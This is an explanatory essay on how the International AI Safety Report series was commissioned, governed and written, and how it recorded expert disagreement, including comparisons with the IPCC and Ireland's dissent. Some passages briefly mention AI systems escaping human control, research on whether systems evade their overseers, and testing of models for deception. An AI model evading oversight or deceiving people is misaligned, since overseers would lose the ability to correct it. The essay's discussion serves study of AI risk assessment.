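# How the International AI Safety Report combined disciplines and handled expert disagreement

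## Why governments commissioned a joint assessment of AI risk in 2023

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. Independent researchers write the reports with advice from experts nominated by about thirty governments and international organisations. The British government commissioned the series in November 2023. Bengio's teams have since published an interim report (May 2024), a first report (January 2025), two shorter Key Updates (late 2025) and a second report (February 2026).

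All of these are assessment reports. An assessment report reviews existing research on a subject, evaluates its reliability, and tells decision-makers what researchers know, what they don't know and where they disagree. It includes no new experiments and leaves the choice of policy to governments.

### The request at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed a joint assessment on 26 October 2023, a week before he was due to host the first international summit on AI safety. In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed the dangers that worried his government: chemical and biological weapons becoming easier to make, cyberattacks, fraud and, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity losing control of AI completely. He acknowledged that some experts think this loss of control will never happen. He also pointed out that only the companies developing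 AI were testing it for safety, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He said governments had no shared understanding of the risks, and he proposed that a global panel of experts, nominated by the countries at the summit, publish a "State of AI Science" report.

The summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They committed to building a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks from "frontier" AI (roughly, models at least as capable as the best of the day). They singled out deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

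On the summit's second day, the UK Government's statement on the "State of the Science" Report (2023) announced that it had commissioned Bengio to chair the work, with a group of "leading AI academics" to support him and a panel of country representatives to advise. Bengio and the academics were to summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material", point out where more research was needed, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. They had to publish before the next summit, which was held a little over six months later. The statement lists 29 countries plus the EU, adding Mexico to those in the declaration, which is why accounts differ slightly on how many countries asked for the report.

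The people who asked for the report disagreed about which risks mattered most. The British hosts' account, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), names a "fragmented and incomplete understanding of frontier AI" as a key challenge. It says participants thought misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. It also records suggestions that AI's wider effects on society might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and a range of views on which risks should come first. The mandate focused on frontier AI, with what the government called a "narrowly defined scope", but the range of topics has shifted from edition to edition.

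The ban on recommendations probably made the joint assessment easier to agree on. China, the EU and the United States regulate AI in different ways, and the signatories of the declaration acknowledged that their approaches might continue to differ. If a body only describes evidence, a government can nominate an expert to it without committing itself to another government's laws. The ban also has a reason in principle, since science alone cannot determine the right amount of caution. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) explains that policymakers themselves have to weigh the opportunities against the risks and decide how cautious to be where a risk remains ambiguous.

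It may not be possible to keep fully to this restriction. Some scholars of climate assessment, where the same rule applies, think that advice always slips in, if only tacitly. That might happen here too. The second report kept its chapter on loss of control and dropped its chapter on copyright, a choice that already gives ministers a hint about priorities.

### What the reports cover

Bengio's team soon chose a different term from the summit's for the subject of its reports, **general-purpose AI**. The first report applies the term to both models and systems. A model, such as GPT-4, is the mathematical core, and a system is the finished product that people use, such as the ChatGPT app that ran on GPT-4. A model counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so, and a system counts if it runs on such a model.

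A model can meet the definition even if it handles only text or works in a single field. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, qualifies because biologists can use it for many distinct purposes. The definition excludes "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as a program that only screens job applications. Military uses of narrow AI, including autonomous weapons, are also out of scope. The signatories at Bletchley had counted some dangerous narrow systems as frontier AI, so the reports cover less in this respect than the declaration that led to them.

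General-purpose AI already existed in 2023, and hundreds of millions of people now use it. It differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a possible future AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

In every full edition the writers have worked through the same three questions:

- What can general-purpose AI do?
- What risks does it pose?
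- How can people manage those risks?

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expanded the questions slightly to include how capabilities might change and how effective risk management methods are. They also narrowed the risks to "emerging" ones, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The new scope excluded bias, privacy and environmental damage, which the first report had covered, as well as copyright.

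Such questions are hard to answer from existing research because the research is so new. The first International AI Safety Report accepted some sources that had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait. It judged them by other signs of quality, such as whether a study discusses objections in good faith and admits the limits of its methods. It also warned that in many cases it would not offer confident views, since a scientific consensus on the risks was still forming.

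### Why no single field can answer

Computer scientists can answer much of the question about capabilities, but of the three questions, the one about risks soon goes beyond their expertise.

Assessing whether AI could help someone carry out a biological attack requires more than one discipline. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that general-purpose AI can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A machine-learning researcher can measure how good such instructions are, but biologists and people who study weapons programmes are needed to judge whether a novice could carry them out in a laboratory and how hard the materials are to get. The second International AI Safety Report says it is still difficult to tell how much those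 material barriers hold anyone back.

Estimating AI's effect on jobs similarly requires knowledge of AI, to judge which tasks a system can do, and economics, to judge what follows for employment and wages, because workers move, prices fall and new kinds of work appear. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, involves still more fields. Computer scientists can study whether a system can evade its overseers and whether it tends to try. Safety engineers know how layers of protection fail in aircraft and power stations. Judging whether a company racing its rivals will keep paying for the oversight it has promised requires knowledge of institutions.

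At the time of the summit, several British academies issued *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, which the Academy of Medical Sciences published. It describes AI as a matter that cuts across science, engineering, the humanities, the social sciences and medicine. After chairing an edition, Bengio likewise called the study of AI safety "fundamentally multidisciplinary" in a post on *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The mandate had asked for AI academics with "the necessary variety of expertise" but named no other discipline.

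### Epistemic trespassing

An expert who answers such questions alone commits what philosophers call **epistemic trespassing**, which is passing judgement on questions in a field where one lacks the relevant expertise. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne introduced the term in *Epistemic Trespassing*, published online in 2018 and in the journal *Mind* in 2019. The paper gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later declared that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Makers of vitamin C tablets profited from his reputation.

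Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Pauling had both in chemistry but too little of either in medicine. Most trespassing is less obvious than his and happens on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, which draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Nearly every risk in the AI reports raises questions of this kind.

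Ballantyne thinks people rarely have grounds to believe that their skills carry over to another field, and this would apply even to a very good computer scientist reasoning carefully about biology. He cites psychological research in which skills that people had learned in one setting often failed them in another, even when the new problem had the same underlying structure. He adds that people who lack the knowledge to judge well in a field also tend to lack the knowledge to notice that they are judging badly. He advises the lone expert either to learn the other field properly or to stop giving confident answers to questions that span both.

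He does allow a third way of talking, which is to say that if the other field shows one thing, then another follows. A machine-learning researcher may properly say that if novices can follow written laboratory protocols, then a model that writes good protocols makes an attack more likely. But a minister wants to know whether an attack is actually more likely. Answering that takes a biologist to judge the condition and a computer scientist to judge what follows from it, so neither can reach the conclusion alone.

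So a panel of several disciplines looks like the obvious remedy. Ballantyne suggests that, since most important questions force people to trespass into other fields, perhaps they should never do it alone. A colleague from the other field can test an answer and supply missing evidence. But he compares such a group to people doing a jigsaw puzzle with different pieces, vocabularies and ideas of the picture, who may well end up "grabbing pieces and bickering" unless someone guides them.

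Somebody still has to combine the contributions, and that person will be an outsider to most of the fields involved. Bengio, who trained as a computer scientist, bears final responsibility for chapters on labour markets and pathogens. Levy and Varley are less strict than Ballantyne about crossing disciplinary boundaries. In *Mind the guardrails*, they argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they must also have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. This may be the most important skill for the chair of an assessment, and it is hard for others to check.

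The other difficulty is that experts within a single field may disagree. Ballantyne asks in a footnote, without answering, how a non-expert can tell whether a collaborator gives a fair picture of the field, and what the non-expert should do if other well-qualified people contradict that collaborator. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. A panel with one economist would hear only one of these views, perhaps without knowing about the other, while a panel with several would hear both and need a way to record the disagreement.

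### The climate panel as a model

Sunak named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a precedent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008), the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, both UN bodies, set it up in 1988, and thousands of experts produce a new synthesis of climate science every five to seven years. The IPCC assesses existing scientific, technical and socio-economic literature on the causes of climate change, its impacts and possible responses. It does not run climate models or take measurements itself, according to its factsheet on sources (IPCC, 2024). Drafts go through several rounds of review, and a second factsheet (IPCC, 2024) describes separate teams of editors who make sure that authors deal with reviewers' comments. Government representatives then work with the experts on the summary. The panel has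 also developed a fixed vocabulary for stating how likely its findings are.

The British government openly borrowed from the IPCC. When it announced the advisory panel on 1 February 2024, in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK Government described the project's guiding principles as "inspired by best practice" at bodies such as the IPCC. But Bengio's team had months where the IPCC takes years, and a much younger literature to work from. Sunak (2023) also set a high standard when he closed the summit, recalling in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that the IPCC was there to reach an international scientific consensus. Fourteen months later, contributors wrote in the first report that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", about capabilities, risks and remedies, and that they hoped to help the world towards greater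 consensus.

### The editions

The government first planned two publications, one each for the summits in Seoul and France. The series continued beyond those two, and by November 2025 the team had concluded that even one report a year was too slow to keep up with the field, according to the press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025).

- **22 May 2024:** Bengio's team delivers the interim report at the AI Seoul Summit. More than 70 experts contributed.
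- **29 January 2025:** The UK government publishes the first report, the work of 96 experts, on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **15 October 2025:** The first Key Update appears, on new capabilities and what they imply for the risks.
- **25 November 2025:** The second Key Update follows, on technical safeguards and risk management.
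- **3 February 2026:** The team releases the second report, with more than 100 experts involved, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India, as it announced through PR Newswire in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

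## Who writes, who advises and who decides

The British government published the rules for the series, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), on 1 February 2024, three months after it commissioned the work. They give the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on each report's scope, writers and content, including the final wording. Other participants draft, comment and organise. The detailed procedures formally covered only the interim report and the first report, but in July 2025 the government still presented the document as the basis for the next edition.

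### How a draft becomes a report

The Chair first decides the report's scope, usually after consulting others. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, thanked the Expert Advisory Panel for comments that helped shape the scope of the interim report. He narrowed the second report to emerging risks after what he called "extensive consultation".

He then appoints the writing group. The Secretariat, which runs the recruitment, advises him. Its staff work at the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montréal. The first report had a scientific lead, a lead writer and 28 other writers. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had a tiered group of two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 others.

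Outside specialists read the early drafts. The 2024 rules do not mention this step, but it was a regular part of the review process by the time of the second report. That report's acknowledgements list about 70 "informal reviewers", who presumably did much of this reading. After this step, the team sends a consolidated draft to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.

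The panel must meet at least twice for each report, and Bengio chairs the meetings. He and the Secretariat seek consensus among its members on the text. If they fail, he decides, and no member has a veto. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's nominee did in the interim report. The second report's team specified that the panel had provided "technical feedback only".

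Bengio chooses the senior advisers, who give the writers direction and advice. They cannot require a change either, and the rules do not provide for a dissenting note from them. This is a strange gap in a process meant to report expert disagreement. Some of the field's best-known opponents are senior advisers, while most panel members work for public bodies. An adviser who thinks a chapter is wrong must rely on the writers to describe the dispute fairly.

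Companies and civil society organisations can only comment. AI Forum New Zealand, which reviewed the first report, wrote that it was one of 80 organisations invited worldwide and that it set up a small committee for the task because the process was confidential. The first report names 33 such reviewers.

Finally, the writers and the Chair review the comments and use those they find appropriate. In every full edition, the team has written that the independent experts, led by the Chair, collectively had "full discretion" over the content. This describes a more collegial arrangement than the rules, which would settle a dispute between Bengio and a writer in Bengio's favour. The phrase is probably meant mainly to make clear that no government could order a change. Bengio wrote in his 2024 and 2025 forewords that the British government's agreement to this independence was important to him.

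The British government does have some informal influence through the Secretariat, whose staff collate the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. They have no authority over the content, but how they sort the comments inevitably affects which ones get attention. Britain has agreed to keep providing the Secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international host for it.

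### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The British government did not copy the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which member governments endorse its reports. Those governments accept the long underlying reports as a whole, adopt the synthesis report section by section, and approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it (IPCC, 2024).

Governments also approve a report's outline before writing begins, and some have tried to keep terms such as "fossil fuel" out, according to *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022). *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how governments and organisations nominate experts, from whom a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The Chair of the AI reports must also seek a range of backgrounds,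 but he picks the writers himself.

An approval session normally takes a week. Delegates propose changes to the summary, and the authors judge whether each change is consistent with the underlying report. If delegates can't agree, the chair sends them to a smaller meeting. A sentence passes once nobody objects.

One of these fights, in September 2013, was about the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change* recounts that large developing countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. One complaint was that a figure ignored greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared for it. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved.

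This process gives governments a sense of ownership. De Pryck and Hulme report that governments are generally expected not to dispute an approved summary in later climate negotiations. They also think that most government comments make the text clearer. Hughes (2024) finds in *The Politics of Approval* that the United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of the people who drafted the summaries in the two most recent rounds of assessment. Approval lets developing countries contest how those authors frame the problem, though poorer countries often lack the staff to do this well.

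The AI reports' writers are at least as concentrated geographically. Only two of the first report's 30 writers listed an institution outside Europe and North America: the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. The panel is much more international, but its members cannot force the writers to change a sentence.

Approval also has drawbacks. Governments may add caveats until a statement is too generic to be useful, or agree to delete it. The philosopher John Broome, an IPCC author, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a synthesis report and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign. After another session, authors complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers.

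Bengio can keep a sentence that a government dislikes, and he can publish within months. But governments have less reason to feel bound by a text they never approved, although even approval doesn't bind them very tightly.

In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

The choice was probably unavoidable for the AI reports. The interim report had to be written in about six months, and there was no agreement on which risks mattered most, so thirty delegations would have struggled to approve a page on loss of control line by line. Bommasani, who helped to write both full reports, thinks the reports should not try to create a consensus. He calls the first report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but says it already took over a hundred people many months,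 and he would leave consensus-building to a scientific conference.

Whether to imitate the IPCC more closely is still an open question. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw both the appeal and the limits of such a body for AI. Their report warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. It argues that protecting an assessment from these pressures, while keeping the legitimacy that broad participation brings, is at least partly a problem of political design.

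### Who the contributors were

The stated number of contributors rose from 75 to 96 and then to "over 100", but most of them did not write the text. The 96 experts who contributed to Bengio's first report were the Chair, 33 panel members, 30 writers and 32 senior advisers. The Chair and the writers, just under a third of the total, controlled the content.

| Role | Interim report | First report | Second report |
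|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Writers, including leads | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Published total | 75 | 96 | over 100 |

For the second report, the people in these roles, together with the Chair and his two special advisers, add up to only 92. The published total must therefore include some other reviewers, and the core group shrank slightly.

The panel members' employers, as named in the contributor lists, fall into three groups. The last column uses the list of Bengio's panel from July 2025, when Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone.

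| Employer | Interim report | First report | July 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, agency or other public body, including international organisations | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| University, research body or policy centre | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Company | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 33 | 31 |

Some cases are debatable. For example, Research Ireland is a state agency that funds research, and the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy is a public body that does research. Even if all such cases went into the second group, at least 17 of the first report's 33 panel members would still count as working for public bodies.

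Some panel members with government posts also have scientific expertise. Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, and Britain a department's chief scientific adviser. But the July 2025 list also includes a deputy general counsel and an associate project manager. Governments can nominate whomever they like, so the panel is made up partly of scientists and partly of officials who can share the findings at home. Under the July 2025 notice, members are responsible for promoting the report in their own countries. Australia later filled its vacant seat with Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency.

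### Disciplines and opposing views

About three-quarters of the first report's 32 senior advisers are computer scientists or engineers. One of the engineers, John McDermid of the University of York, specialises in the safety of critical systems. Advisers from other fields include two economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund. Alondra Nelson is a sociologist, Helen Margetts a political scientist and Lee Tiedrich a lawyer.

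None of the 32 is a biologist, although the report has a chapter on biological and chemical attacks. Expertise in biology had to come from writers such as Nicole Wheeler, who works on biosecurity, or from reviewers. The lack of a biologist among the 32 is a weakness if, as Ballantyne argues, people outside a field are bad at noticing their own mistakes in it.

Bengio brought in people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who warn of catastrophe, are senior advisers, as is Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such warnings are overstated. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author and one of the best-known sceptics, helps draft the text as a member of the writing group, while Hinton and Russell only advise. But Bengio, who has himself warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, has the final say. Hinton, Kapoor and Acemoglu all joined after the interim report.

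Only 13 of the second report's 33 writers had written for the first. Those who left included Emma Strubell, who studies the energy use of AI, and Deborah Raji, who studies bias and auditing. The newcomers included Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and two researchers from Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI. These changes fit the report's narrower scope, which dropped bias and the environment. They also show how much depends on the Chair's power to choose both the topics and the people.

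### Following the labour market chapter

The contributor lists do not match writers to chapters, so an outsider can only partly trace a specialist's influence. The most likely drafters of the material on labour markets include Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who studies AI's effects on workers, and Lucia Velasco, an economist at Maastricht University. Both worked on the first and second reports.

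Acemoglu and Gourinchas could comment on the first report's chapter as senior advisers. Gourinchas was not a senior adviser for the second report, which left Acemoglu as the only economist in that role. But the second report's informal reviewers included David Autor and Anton Korinek, economists who have written extensively about automation.

An economist's judgement could therefore enter through the first draft, an outside specialist's corrections or a senior adviser's comments. The lists do not show whether that judgement survived into the published report. If Acemoglu and Korinek gave conflicting advice about wages, for example, the writers could report both views, choose one or write a sentence vague enough to fit both, and Bengio would make the final decision.

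This would be easier to check if the team published the comments and its replies, which the rules do not require. The IPCC releases comments on its drafts, and Hughes used them to show how rich and poor countries tried to change the same passages in opposite directions.

### Companies

Bengio at first tried to keep companies out, writing in the Chair's note to the interim report that the team had "intentionally excluded" input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. Yet Hiroaki Kitano, a senior executive at Sony, was on the panel for Japan, and the Mexican and Philippine nominees also worked for companies. Governments choose the panel, so Bengio could not have applied his policy to it. The inconsistency is less serious because none of the three companies was a leading developer of general-purpose AI.

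Companies influenced the report more through the literature. They do much of the research on their own models, and the interim report cites a good deal of it. Its reference list has an asterisk beside anything an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies.

For the first report, Bengio invited companies to submit evidence, and 14 of them appear as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The second report lists 18 companies, which include OpenAI for the first time but not Zhipu or any other Chinese developer.

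The UK Government nevertheless wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first report, just before it praised the input of industry leaders. Both statements can be true only if "influence" means control. Companies know things about their models that nobody else does, so leaving them out would have made the report worse. But they also have an interest in how the report describes their safeguards. Because the review was confidential, readers cannot tell which comments changed the text. The 2024 rules call for transparency about contributors' interests but set out no procedure for declaring them, whereas the IPCC has a detailed policy on conflicts of interest.

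### The missing American nominee

The United States took part in the first two editions through Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. In July 2025 the panel list named Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. In November the second Key Update (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) still described a panel with representatives of 30 countries. The second report, published in February 2026, lists 29 countries, and the United States is not among them. Bengio's website gives the same number.

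Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report, saying it had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The 2024 rules contain no signing step, so he may have meant that it did not want its name on the list. The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. The United States may have objected to the content, or it may have been retreating from international agreements more widely, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

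The IPCC approves summaries by consensus, so a reluctant government can hold one up. Bengio could publish the report without American support, but he lost the formal backing of the country where most leading AI developers are based.

### Whose view is it?

Each full edition carries a disclaimer. In the interim report and the first report, it states that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", any particular writer or adviser, or any government involved. It still gives the Chair, Bengio, ultimate responsibility for the report.

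Bengio and colleagues softened the wording in 2026 to "does not necessarily represent", which makes more sense because some contributors surely agree with most of the text.

The disclaimers describe the report as a synthesis of existing research, which suggests how someone can be responsible for it without believing every sentence. A contributor can think that a chapter fairly describes the evidence on job losses and still expect more or fewer losses than the chapter implies. Bengio is answerable for whether the description is fair, even where the report departs from his own opinion.

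This works less well where evidence is thin and the writers have to use their own judgement. Existing research does not settle whether a risk deserves a chapter or a minority view deserves a sentence. Under the rules the Chair makes these choices, and in practice so do the writers he appointed. The contributor list shows that people such as Hinton, Narayanan and the governments' nominees had a chance to comment, not that they agree with any particular passage.

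## The interim report of May 2024 and its recorded objections

The British government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit. Bengio's team had written it in about six months. The UK government's rules required the writers to explain where and why researchers in the wider field disagreed about AI. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel could also object to the draft itself, and any who still disagreed with the near-final version could have their view printed.

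One member, Ciarán Seoighe, recorded objections. His two short entries are the only ones on the last page before the glossary, headed "Differing views". Seoighe was then deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, a state agency that funded research.

### Ireland's two entries

In the first entry, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report describes the future of AI as open, but he thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

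In the second, he asked that future editions assess how generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. He wanted them to cover regulation as well as technical remedies, and to explain how human rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys a system. He called the absence of these assessments a significant omission.

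Neither entry disputes a finding. Seoighe agreed with the report's message but doubted that readers would take it in. Before publication, he supported the project in the Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, saying that the report would be crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate. The Irish Times' *Making safe AI work for us* (2024), a sponsored article published the day before the report, quotes him as saying that the future of AI is "not pre-determined" and depends on what societies and governments decide. Bengio's team wrote almost the same thing in the report's conclusion.

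Seoighe had a point about the tone, though much of it came from the mandate. The interim report focused on risks and left out most of the benefits. It discussed technical remedies at length but policy interventions only briefly, and it concluded that no known technical method gives strong assurance against harm. A minister would therefore read a long list of dangers, followed by remedies that only partly work, and find little about laws and regulation, which ministers control. Granting Seoighe's second request might have partly addressed his first complaint. The rules barred recommendations but would probably have allowed a neutral description of how different countries regulate AI.

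The word "excessively" is harder to defend. The writers found no strong evidence that the systems of the time helped people make biological weapons, and they reported that many economists expected new jobs to offset job losses, possibly completely. They also covered some of the social effects he wanted, in sections on disinformation, bias and privacy. Still, outside critics also found the reports too pessimistic.

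### The silence of the other members

One objector out of 32 looks like near-unanimity, but the other 31 may have kept quiet for various reasons.

The UK government's press release for the launch, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), quotes five panel members, all of whom spoke favourably of the report. Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee, called it the most comprehensive and balanced view to date of the risks, and Israel's Ziv Katzir also praised its balance. So at least two members disagreed with Seoighe about the tone. But the government chose these quotations, and 26 members appear in neither the press release nor the appendix.

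Other members may have had less to object to at the end because their comments had already changed the draft. China's nominee, Yi Zeng, said he was glad that the report had incorporated his major suggestions.

In a press release, Bronwyn Fox of Australia commended the report and said she looked forward to her country "elevating the voices and experience of First Nations peoples in future reports". This is a wish for later editions, much like Seoighe's second entry, but it does not appear in the appendix, so members could evidently have reservations without recording them there.

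Diplomacy and time pressure probably discouraged objections too. More than half of the members worked for public bodies, and an objection printed beside a country's name can look like a government's official position. Members could object only when they received the near-final version, shortly before the summit. A busy official with a moderate complaint might reasonably have decided not to raise it.

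Seoighe may also have spoken for more than one person. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), an article on the first report, he described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts. The appendix doesn't indicate whether anyone else shared his view. It summarises his position and reasons in a few lines, without a reply from the writers.

The contributors wrote in the interim report that they still disagreed about capabilities, risks and remedies, sometimes on major questions. None of those questions appears under "Differing views" in the appendix, where senior advisers had no right to an entry. The appendix therefore recorded very little of the disagreement inside the project.

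### Why the appendix disappeared

The contents lists of the first and second reports show no such appendix. The rules of February 2024 covered both the interim report and the first report, and the UK Government stated that the team had followed those rules. An appendix was therefore an option for the first report, but apparently nobody used it, though someone may have used a footnote instead, which the rules also allowed.

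Seoighe was still on the panel and may have been satisfied. In the first report, Bengio's team warned that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", insisted that people's choices determine its future, and wrote that AI helps people and organisations in most of its applications. These passages closely address his complaint about tone, although the team did not credit him in the report.

His second request was less successful. The first report still concentrated on technical approaches to managing risk. In the second, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope and left broader concerns such as human rights and fairness to other assessments, including the UN panel's. They did add chapters on human autonomy and on making society more resilient.

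It is less certain whether the option lapsed before the second report. The original rules called for a review before any editions after the first report. In July 2025, the government's page on Bengio's panel still stated that the report could note dissenting views. By October, the first Key Update described the panel's role as technical feedback only. The option probably remained formally available but lost much of its purpose, because members who give only technical feedback have less need to dissent from the result. The United States withheld its name from the second report, which has no dissenting appendix giving the reason.

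People designing other panels have also considered publishing dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) includes a general statement that members need not endorse every point. This protects the members but doesn't show readers which sentence someone disputes, as a footnote would.

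### Why experts differ, according to the interim report

In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that he wanted to help policymakers by "dissecting" the differences between experts. The writers came closest to a general diagnosis in their executive summary, where they traced different views on the severe risks to three expectations:

- what steps society will take to limit the risks
- how well those steps will work
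- how fast capabilities will advance

The third expectation is partly a technical matter. Developers had been increasing the computing power they used for training about fourfold a year. The writers estimated that if this continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, with training methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. Experts could accept all these figures and still expect different results, because the figures measure only what goes into a model. The writers said the underlying dispute was whether more resources and refinements of existing techniques would be enough to fix problems such as unreliability, or whether researchers would first need new breakthroughs.

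Experts also disagreed about what existing systems could do. Researchers can observe only a system's behaviour and have to infer its capabilities from that. One researcher may see correct reasoning where another sees an imitation that will fail on the next problem. The interim report dealt with this by pairing each skill with a limitation, such as broad knowledge with a tendency towards self-contradiction.

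The other two expectations are about society. Two security researchers might agree on how well a model can find flaws in software but disagree about whether companies will repair those flaws in time. They would then estimate the danger differently, and computer science couldn't settle their disagreement. Economists and political scientists might know more, but they would still have to guess what governments will do, including the governments that commissioned the report.

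This is a good diagnosis, although the summary offers no survey or other evidence for it. It also exposes a weakness in the project, because the writers named society's reactions as a main source of disagreement but left much of that subject out. They gave little space to policy interventions and did not discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development. More time alone would not have solved this, because the rules required neutrality on policy.

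The interim report did better with a narrower dispute, over whether general-purpose AI can ever be fair. It first gave mathematical results suggesting that, under reasonable assumptions, a system cannot meet every definition of fairness at once. It then gave the reply of researchers who found that developers can often meet several definitions together without losing much accuracy. One example was COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and is biased against African Americans by some measures but not others. Presenting both sides shows that the two camps are partly answering different questions, one about perfect fairness and the other about practical improvement.

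In the conclusion to the first report, Bengio's team gave a different explanation for the disagreement over severe risks. They wrote that experts interpret the existing evidence differently, with some expecting such risks to be decades away and others expecting them within a few years. The interim version is more useful to a minister because it separates doubts about the technology from doubts about what governments and companies will do.

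### The precautionary principle

The interim report's conclusion contains an argument that fits poorly with the rules. The writers reasoned that AI's effects would probably be profound and that progress might stay rapid, so the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need to broker consensus", along with investment in studying and reducing the risks.

The precautionary principle usually means that, where harm could be serious, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. It is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and scientific evidence can't show that it is correct. Critics object that precautions can also do harm, for example by delaying a useful technology. The writers left it to policymakers in the introduction to judge how much caution ambiguous risks deserve, but in the conclusion they adopted the principle, which partly answers that question.

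They asked for little on the basis of the sentence, mainly research and discussion, and no panel member recorded an objection to it. John McDermid, a senior adviser, worded the point more carefully in the press release, saying the report would be particularly relevant to "those wishing to apply the precautionary principle". His wording leaves readers to decide whether to apply that principle.

Bengio's team removed the phrase, which had given the reason for the advice, from the corresponding sentence of the first report but kept the "urgent need". They also replaced the reference to brokering consensus with one to working towards international agreement, which is if anything a stronger request. The second report ends more cautiously, with a statement that it is "not prescriptive about what should be done".

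### What Bengio wanted to improve

Bengio added a two-page note to the interim report about its shortcomings. He was satisfied with the report given the time available, but he wrote that it covered many important issues only briefly or not at all. The team had excluded companies and consulted only a few civil society organisations, and he wanted evidence from both groups for the next edition.

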